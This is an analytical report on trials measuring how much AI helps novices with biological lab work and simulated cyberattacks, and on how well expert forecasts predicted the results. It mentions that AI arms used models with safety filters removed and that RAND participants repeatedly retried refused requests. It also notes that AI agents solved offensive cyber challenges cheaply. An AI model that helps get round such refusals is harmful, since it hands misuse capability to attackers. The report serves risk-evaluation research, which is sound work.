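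OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Participants had up to five hours to answer five research questions about biological threats, and specialists who didn't know who had used AI graded the answers from 1 to 10.

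Average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two can't be compared reliably because only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that never refused a question. OpenAI suspected that people with GPT-4 scored higher on completeness partly because language models write long answers, while people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

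The trial measured how well people could find and write down information, and involved no laboratory work. Like the ratings in RAND's planning exercise, its scores can't be converted into a chance of success. Its one observation about the baseline came from the participants' search records, which suggested that relevant publications were easier to find than OpenAI had expected.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

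The best measured baseline for laboratory work comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in full. The 153 participants were novices with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

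The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. They provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included irrelevant items, but gave no instruction except safety training. Participants could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total). They weren't allowed to study for the tasks at home.

The 77 people in the AI arm could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The 76 in the control arm had the ordinary internet, but the organisers blocked AI websites and AI-written search summaries on the laptops and the network. People in both arms could read online forums but couldn't post questions, and they had no email or messaging, because a reply from an expert would have amounted to mentoring.

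The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from. Participants knew which arm they were in, so those without AI could have become discouraged. However, participants in both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which suggests that discouragement didn't distort the baseline much.

| Task | Succeeded without AI (of 76) | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Ratio of success rates |
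|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core task) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring a sample | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 |

The main measure, fixed in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. The baseline was 6.6%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 14%. None of the differences between the arms was statistically significant. But when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, AI's advantage in growing cells was significant, at 80% with AI against 63% without.

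The control arm also shows that treating linked steps as independent can be misleading. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, or about one of the arm's 76 participants, but five people completed all three. Part of this difference arose because only people who had succeeded in growing cells could try to produce the virus. But success at the DNA task was also more common among those who produced the virus (five of nine) than among the rest (nine of 67).

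### Estimating a small effect from few successes

Only nine people across the two arms completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The organisers had planned for a much higher baseline success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

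They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a further analysis, which they had not planned before the trial. In simplified form, their model is:

log-odds of success = task difficulty + participant's skill + effect of AI on that task

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and the effect of AI is zero for people in the control arm. The model estimates a separate AI effect for each task, under the assumption that these effects are similar. Data from tasks with many successes therefore help estimate the effect for tasks with few.

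In the model, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). If 10% of novices could do a task without AI, about 14% could do it with AI (range 7% to 26%). The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

Pooling can change a result considerably. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32 because it draws on tasks where AI users did better. The pooled estimate is an improvement only if how much AI helps with one task is a good guide to how much it helps with another. This may not be true, since AI models gave adequate instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on the DNA task.

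Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of people completed the step with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. A model that allows for the order of the steps gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. People with AI also finished growing cells about six days earlier on average.

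Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less confident that it had. Both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource. Even someone who has just done a task without AI may therefore be a poor judge of how much AI would add.

Novices seem to gain much more from AI when the tasks are on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with a science background did longer programming tasks. The organisers classed all of them as biology novices based on the training they reported. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, and cites the study's figure of a 4.16-fold improvement. The two percentages give a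 ratio of only 3.4, so the study's figure must come from a different calculation. Both ratios are well above 1.4, but they apply to answering questions, and the post points out that accuracy was still low with AI.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The low success rates in the laboratory could mean that novices mainly lacked manual skill. The DNA task helps check this because participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who ordered materials ordered the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so most failures seemed to happen during the lab work.

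In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the laboratory notebooks and AI conversations. They found that many of the 56 had ordered several items, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the hands-on work, 12 did. That is a success rate of 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original count.

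The 41% is an imperfect measure of manual skill. People who chose the right materials may have been more careful in general, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench even with the same materials. The recount also used each person's last attempt, so someone who started with the right materials, made a mistake by hand and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having failed because of their choice of materials.

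These figures are for the AI arm, so they don't change this task's baseline of 14 successes among 76 people. They do help in estimating how long AI's contribution will stay small. If poor choices caused many of the failures, better advice could raise the success rate without making anyone more skilful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions much better. The success rate without AI therefore still applies, but the mid-2025 uplift of 1.4 is probably out of date.

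### RAND's cyber trial

RAND ran a trial of similar size in cybersecurity for the UK AI Security Institute, from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI. Participants had eight hours to work on three simulated attacks, each of which linked several challenges into a complete operation. RAND sorted them into skill tiers, from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

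| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest attack with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge with AI, relative to those who finished without | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

Most of the estimated gains in completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. The speed figures cover only people who finished, so they may understate the benefit of AI. If AI allows some slow workers to finish who would otherwise have run out of time, those workers lower the AI group's average speed. Safeguards reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three further attempts to get an answer.

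Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. In the Active Site trial, AI users were also more likely to start tasks and get through the early steps.

Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. A result like this shows that a task is hard but gives little idea of how hard. If none of 78 people in a control arm succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 4%, or it could be one in a million. An expert panel might have a useful opinion about which is closer, but a trial of this size couldn't prove that opinion wrong.

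### When AI can do the task alone

The harder attacks soon became feasible. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. They used models publicly available in April 2026 and simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

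In one case a model built on progress that a different model had already made, so not every run started from scratch. But the change from near-universal failure to success on every challenge is too large for this to explain. The people in the trial used AI as a chatbot and had to understand its advice and carry it out themselves, while a novice using an agent no longer needs to do either.

Once AI always succeeds, the uplift depends entirely on the baseline. The ratio is one divided by the success rate without AI, which comes to 25 if that rate is 4% and 1,000 if it is 0.1%. RAND's control arm can't distinguish between these, and a new control arm would be harder to run, partly because cheating has become much more effective. If a share c of the control arm secretly uses AI and succeeds at rate s, then:

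measured baseline = (1 − c) × true baseline + c × s

In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted using AI once or occasionally, and another 7 gave no answer. If AI multiplied a user's chances of success by 1.4, those four would have raised the measured baseline by only about 2% in relative terms, or about 6% if the other seven also used it. If 5% of a control arm instead used an agent that always succeeds, a true baseline of 1% would appear to be about 6%.

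Trials are also slow to organise. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post for METR (2026) by Righetti, a senior author of both the trial and the GovAI estimates. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than finding money, and proposes running such trials about twice a year. Adding another AI model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

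A new model makes the results of an AI arm out of date, but people without AI don't improve in the same way. Organisers could therefore compare future AI users with the 76 people who worked without AI in 2025. But they would lose random assignment, the main advantage of a controlled trial. A higher success rate in 2027 might come from better AI, more able recruits or a better-equipped laboratory.

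There may also be less demand for trial arms without AI. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs human uplift studies, quotes a definition of them as measuring AI's effects on performance "relative to a status quo". A developer could treat its previous model as the status quo, and the trial then wouldn't measure how hard the task was before AI.

### How a trial differs from the real task

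A trial's baseline is accurate only for the conditions the organisers set. Several features of these trials make a harmful task look easier than it was before AI, and others make it look harder.

| Feature of the trial | How it makes the real barrier look | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied laboratory and materials | Lower | Nobody has to pay for equipment, obtain it or hide it |
| Separate, simplified tasks | Lower | Nobody has to combine the tasks into a complete project |
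| Short duration | Higher | Some people who fail would succeed with more time |
| Ban on outside help | Higher | A real attacker could ask or hire someone |
| Paid volunteers | Either | Pay keeps people working, but they lack an attacker's motives |
| AI use in the control arm | Lower | Some successes are partly due to AI |
| Few successes | Either | One or two people can change the rate considerably |

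Supplying participants with materials probably matters most in biology trials. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project on their own. This limitation matters less when checking Righetti's figures, because Righetti also assumes a working laboratory.

The time limit matters more in the cyber trial. SaferAI's modellers assumed that a successful ransomware attempt takes ten person-days, but RAND's participants had eight hours. Nearly all of them failed, but the success rate could have been much higher over several weeks, the time that RAND's scale gives an OC2 attacker. The Active Site trial was longer, but participants could not start its last task until the 23rd of the 39 sessions. The control arm's median time to succeed at growing cells was 45 days, near the end of the study. More people would probably have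 succeeded if the trial had continued.

Paying participants can keep people in a trial who would otherwise give up. Active Site's participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, whereas experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected only 35% of science graduates to keep trying for three months. The trial's baseline is therefore closer to the success rate of people who put in a fixed amount of effort than to the rate for everyone who starts. Of the 64 people in the control arm who attended nearly every session, five (7.8%) completed the core tasks, only slightly above the 6.6% for the whole arm.

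The volunteers also scored above average on a test of non-verbal reasoning, at about 115, where the population average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of success at growing cells. If a typical group had half the odds, the 55% baseline for that task would fall to about 38%. This extrapolation is rough because only 127 people took the test, and they took it at the end of the study.

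The baseline can also depend on how success is defined. Active Site's organisers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original value after the study, but before they knew which participants had used AI. The original mark was unrealistic given the limited materials they had supplied, so they set the new one to match what their own staff achieved. That was sensible, but a different mark would have changed the number of successes.

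Even a perfectly measured proxy leaves part of the original question to experts:

P(harmful task) = P(proxy task) × P(harmful task, given success at the proxy)

A control arm measures how often people complete a proxy task without AI, but experts must still estimate how many of those people could go on to complete the harmful task. For instance, if experts thought that between a fifth and a half of the people who completed the three core tasks could do so, a 6.6% baseline would imply a success rate of 1.3% to 3.3%. This calculation assumes that anyone capable of the harmful task could also do the proxy. Experts have a narrower question to answer than they would without the trial, and they can base their estimates on what people did in it. They may still be wrong, especially if the parts of the harmful task that the proxy leaves out need different skills.

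Organisers could test proxy tasks by giving them to people with known levels of skill. If trained biologists hardly did better than novices, the tasks would be a poor measure of biological skill. If almost all the biologists succeeded, the novices' failures would be better evidence that they lacked the necessary skill. Neither result would show how well the proxy tasks represent the parts of a harmful task that the organisers left out.

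Cybersecurity trials often leave out defenders. The challenges in RAND's trial used vulnerable systems that nobody was defending, which makes an attack look easier than it would be against an alert company. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect an attack and respond, but note that such tests are much more expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Anyone reporting a baseline from such a test would have to describe the defenders as well as the attackers.

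## Expert forecasts compared with a trial's results

The control arm of the laboratory trial recorded what 76 novices achieved without AI, so expert forecasts can be checked against its results. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while the trial was still running. Before any results were available, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. It asked them what percentage of novices in each arm would complete all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus).

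| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Whole panel's median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group's median forecast was too high for both arms. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the results, the biosecurity experts were in between, and the superforecasters were closest.

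### What five successes can show

Only five people succeeded in the control arm, and another 76 similar novices might easily have produced three successes or eight. The Wilson method, a standard way to put a range around a percentage, gives the true success rates that are compatible with the result:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (5/76), n is the number of people (76), and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. The formula gives a range of about 3% to 14%. The whole panel's 12% and the superforecasters' 8% are inside this range, while the virologists' 30% is far above it. A control arm of this size would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time if the true rate were 12%, and about once in two million trials if it were 30%.

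The panel's median forecast for the baseline may therefore have been right, and the trial's novices may have done slightly worse than their true rate by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the AI arm's result. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of 2% to 13%, and even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is above that range.

The panel overestimated uplift in percentage points. Its medians imply a gain of 15 points, and the superforecasters' medians imply 8, while the trial's 95% range runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. It is less clear whether the panel overestimated the ratio, because the trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62 includes the doubling that the panel expected. The virologists' medians were the least accurate for both arms, yet they imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks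 in their pooled analysis. A forecaster can badly misjudge how many novices will succeed and still be roughly right about how much AI multiplies that number. These ratios compare group medians, though, so they may not match what any one forecaster expected.

### Did superforecasters beat practitioners?

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. For the control arm, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the virologists (median 30%) with everyone else (median 10%), which gave p = 0.18. It also compared the superforecasters (median 8%) with the two expert groups combined (median 20%), which gave p = 0.73. It used t-tests, which compare averages rather than medians. A few superforecasters with very high guesses could have pulled their group's average up towards the experts', which may be why the second p-value was so high.

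The institute also repeatedly drew random samples from its respondents to see whether the order of the groups would hold. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The institute calls this order robust, which seems generous because it may have failed in almost a quarter of the samples.

The superforecasters' performance across all 12 questions that the institute could score is a better argument for them. The institute ranked respondents with a rule that rewards ranges that are both accurate and narrow. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If the top 15 had been picked at random, the chance of including no virologist would have been about 1.5%. But the institute chose the cut-off of 15 after trying others, and all 12 questions concerned the same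 trial, so anyone who expected novices to struggle probably did well on several of them.

The superforecasters may also have been helped by a tendency to give low estimates, since the trial's success rate was low. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams describes an earlier forecasting tournament in which superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did, except for natural pathogens, where their median was slightly higher. A trial with tasks that most novices can complete would help show whether superforecasters are skilled at these forecasts or just tend to guess low.

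### The planners' assumption

The trial's designers also overestimated how many participants would succeed. Hong and colleagues report that the designers assumed a success rate of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it for each core task when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Core task | Without AI: planned | Without AI: observed | With AI: planned | With AI: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
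| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The trial's designers based their assumptions about novices' success rates on expert advice and pilot tests, both of which had made the tasks look considerably easier than they were. The assumed success rate was almost exactly right for growing cells, but more than three times too high for assembling DNA and for producing the virus.

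To get from the separate tasks to 18.8%, the designers assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at growing cells and success at producing the virus:

P(both) = 0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) ≈ 0.32

Multiplying this by the 58.5% for assembling DNA gives 18.8%. This multiplication assumes that success at the DNA task is independent of success at the other two, which the control arm's results contradicted. With the observed rate for each task and the same assumption, the designers would have expected only about 2% to complete all three, so their errors partly cancelled out. A forecaster could likewise have given a good overall figure while being wrong about every task.

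The high assumption left the trial too small. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the expected difference, the usual approximation is:

people per arm = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

At the designers' rates, the trial would need about 72 people per arm, close to the 75 they aimed for. But it would need about 350 per arm to detect a doubling from a baseline of 6.6%.

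Better forecasts could have revealed the problem in advance. A trial based on the whole panel's median forecasts would have needed about 115 people per arm, and one based on the superforecasters' medians would have needed about 280. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects predictions of research results, recommends using forecasts in this way. It suggests averaging several people's forecasts, moving the average towards realistic benchmarks and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. In this case the forecasts came too late, because the novices were already at work.

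### A skill that proved easier than expected

Hong and colleagues say that far more people in the control arm succeeded at growing cells than anyone had anticipated. More than half of the novices in that arm did so without a mentor or AI, although specialists often treat growing cells as a skill that depends on tacit knowledge, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

That challenges a common belief, but the trial's designers had planned for 53%, so it can't have surprised them much. They misjudged where AI would help. They expected it to raise success by 5 percentage points for growing cells and 27 points for assembling DNA. In the trial, success with AI was 14 points higher for growing cells and 3 points lower for assembling DNA. Both differences are uncertain, but AI appeared to help most with growing cells, the core task where the designers had expected it to help least.

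### Why most guesses were too high

The curse of knowledge explains the virologists' forecasts well, since the group with the most relevant experience gave the highest estimates. The pattern across tasks also fits this explanation. Assembling DNA begins with choosing the right items from a long stock list, a choice that may seem obvious to anyone who has made it many times. Loewenstein's picture experiments suggested that the bias would be strongest for this kind of insight.

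Expertise inflation predicts the opposite, that the virologists would give the panel's lowest estimates. It may still explain the belief that nobody can learn to grow cells without a mentor. The trial can't test whether virologists also exaggerate the difficulty of a complete harmful task while underestimating the difficulty of routine work. They might, because they have watched students learn routine work but have never watched anyone attempt a complete harmful task.

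Some forecasters may have pictured an easier trial. Participants worked without instructions or help, for about half the hours of eight full-time weeks, but "eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory" could suggest a summer placement with a supervisor nearby. A virologist would be especially likely to think of summer students, so this explanation also fits the order of the groups. The lower pass mark for producing the virus can't explain the overestimates, because it made success easier.

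It is therefore hard to tell whether the curse of knowledge or a misreading of the trial's conditions explains the forecasts. Organisers could find out by testing forecasters on the rules before accepting their predictions. If virologists who knew exactly how little help the novices would get still answered 30%, the curse of knowledge would be the better explanation.

Neither gives an obvious reason to expect a large benefit from AI, but research on forecasting experiments does. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 social-science projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, though their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't make people more accurate, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. *Simple models predict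 behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* is less favourable to specialists.

The 2022 paper found that behavioural scientists predicted no better than simple rules, and often worse, and that they systematically overestimated how well interventions work. In the AI trial, the simple rule of predicting that AI would make no difference came closer to the observed ratio than any group's median forecasts.

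Hong and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Vivalt's result when discussing their own low completion rates, but overestimating a treatment's effect can't explain a high forecast for the control arm, which received no treatment. The panel probably made two separate mistakes, one about novices and one about AI. The mistake about novices was largest among virologists. The mistake about AI looks like ordinary optimism about whatever an experiment is testing, perhaps strengthened by the high scores AI models had recently achieved on written biology tests.

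### How forecasters revised their views

Three months after the first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel again, and 65 of the 77 members replied. By then they had learned the trial's results and seen one another's forecasts. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

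A modest change makes sense, because a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that prevent an epidemic. The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to complete a full harmful task by much more. When they considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the epidemic risk rose only to 0.7%.

The survey can't show how much of the revision was due to the trial. The nine people who raised their estimates may have been reacting to other members' forecasts, or to three months of news about AI. A comparison group that saw no results would have helped, as would a group that saw the results but not the other forecasts.

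Forecasts of epidemic risk also moved noticeably closer together, but that doesn't prove they were accurate. People who see the same result and the same set of forecasts tend to move towards the same numbers, even if those numbers are wrong.

Their forecasts for a repeat of the trial in 2026 show how this can happen. The median forecast for the AI arm was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In an arm of 77 people, the only result in that range is five successes, which would occur only about 18% of the time even if the true rate were 7%. The 2025 result was compatible with anything from 2% to 13%, so the forecasters' central guesses were much closer together than the evidence could justify, though each forecaster may have allowed for a wide range of outcomes.

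The forecasts could easily be too low as well. Forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach only 11% by 2030, but 2026 models already avoid several of the mistakes that misled novices in the trial.

The 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial's results didn't agree on the risk of an epidemic either. Before seeing those results, they gave a median estimate of 0.18%, not far from the whole panel's 0.3%, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range. People can agree on how novices will do in a laboratory and still disagree about who would attempt an attack and what would happen next.

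### What one trial can settle

The trial is strong evidence that the virologists' baseline of 30% was too high for these novices, tasks and conditions. If 20% of similar novices succeeded with AI in a future trial, that would be three times the measured baseline, but compared with the virologists' baseline, AI would appear to have lowered the success rate.

Righetti, writing for METR, says that novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement before the trial supplied a baseline. But Righetti stresses that the trial directly tested only whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. It provides little evidence of how well virologists would predict the performance of trained biologists or teams. Testing those groups would require different and harder trials.

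Even for novices, whether experts' forecasts are too high or too low depends on the tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where people worked at computers, average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5% without AI to 28% with it. On one programming task, they rose from 17% to 78%. A panel that expected AI to double novices' performance would have guessed far too low on both. The laboratory result therefore doesn't show that experts overestimate uplift in general.

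Misuse panels can now use the measured success rates for the closely related seed questions they have lacked, as long as their members haven't already seen the results. But the rates come from one group of novices in one laboratory, so an expert who happened to picture that group correctly could get more weight than they deserved.

No published study appears to have made a similar comparison in cybersecurity. RAND's summary of its trial with 157 participants doesn't mention any expert forecasts of the results. Organisers could still ask penetration testers who haven't read about the trial to estimate how well its control arm did. The easiest of the three attacks would make the best test, since almost nobody completed the other two.
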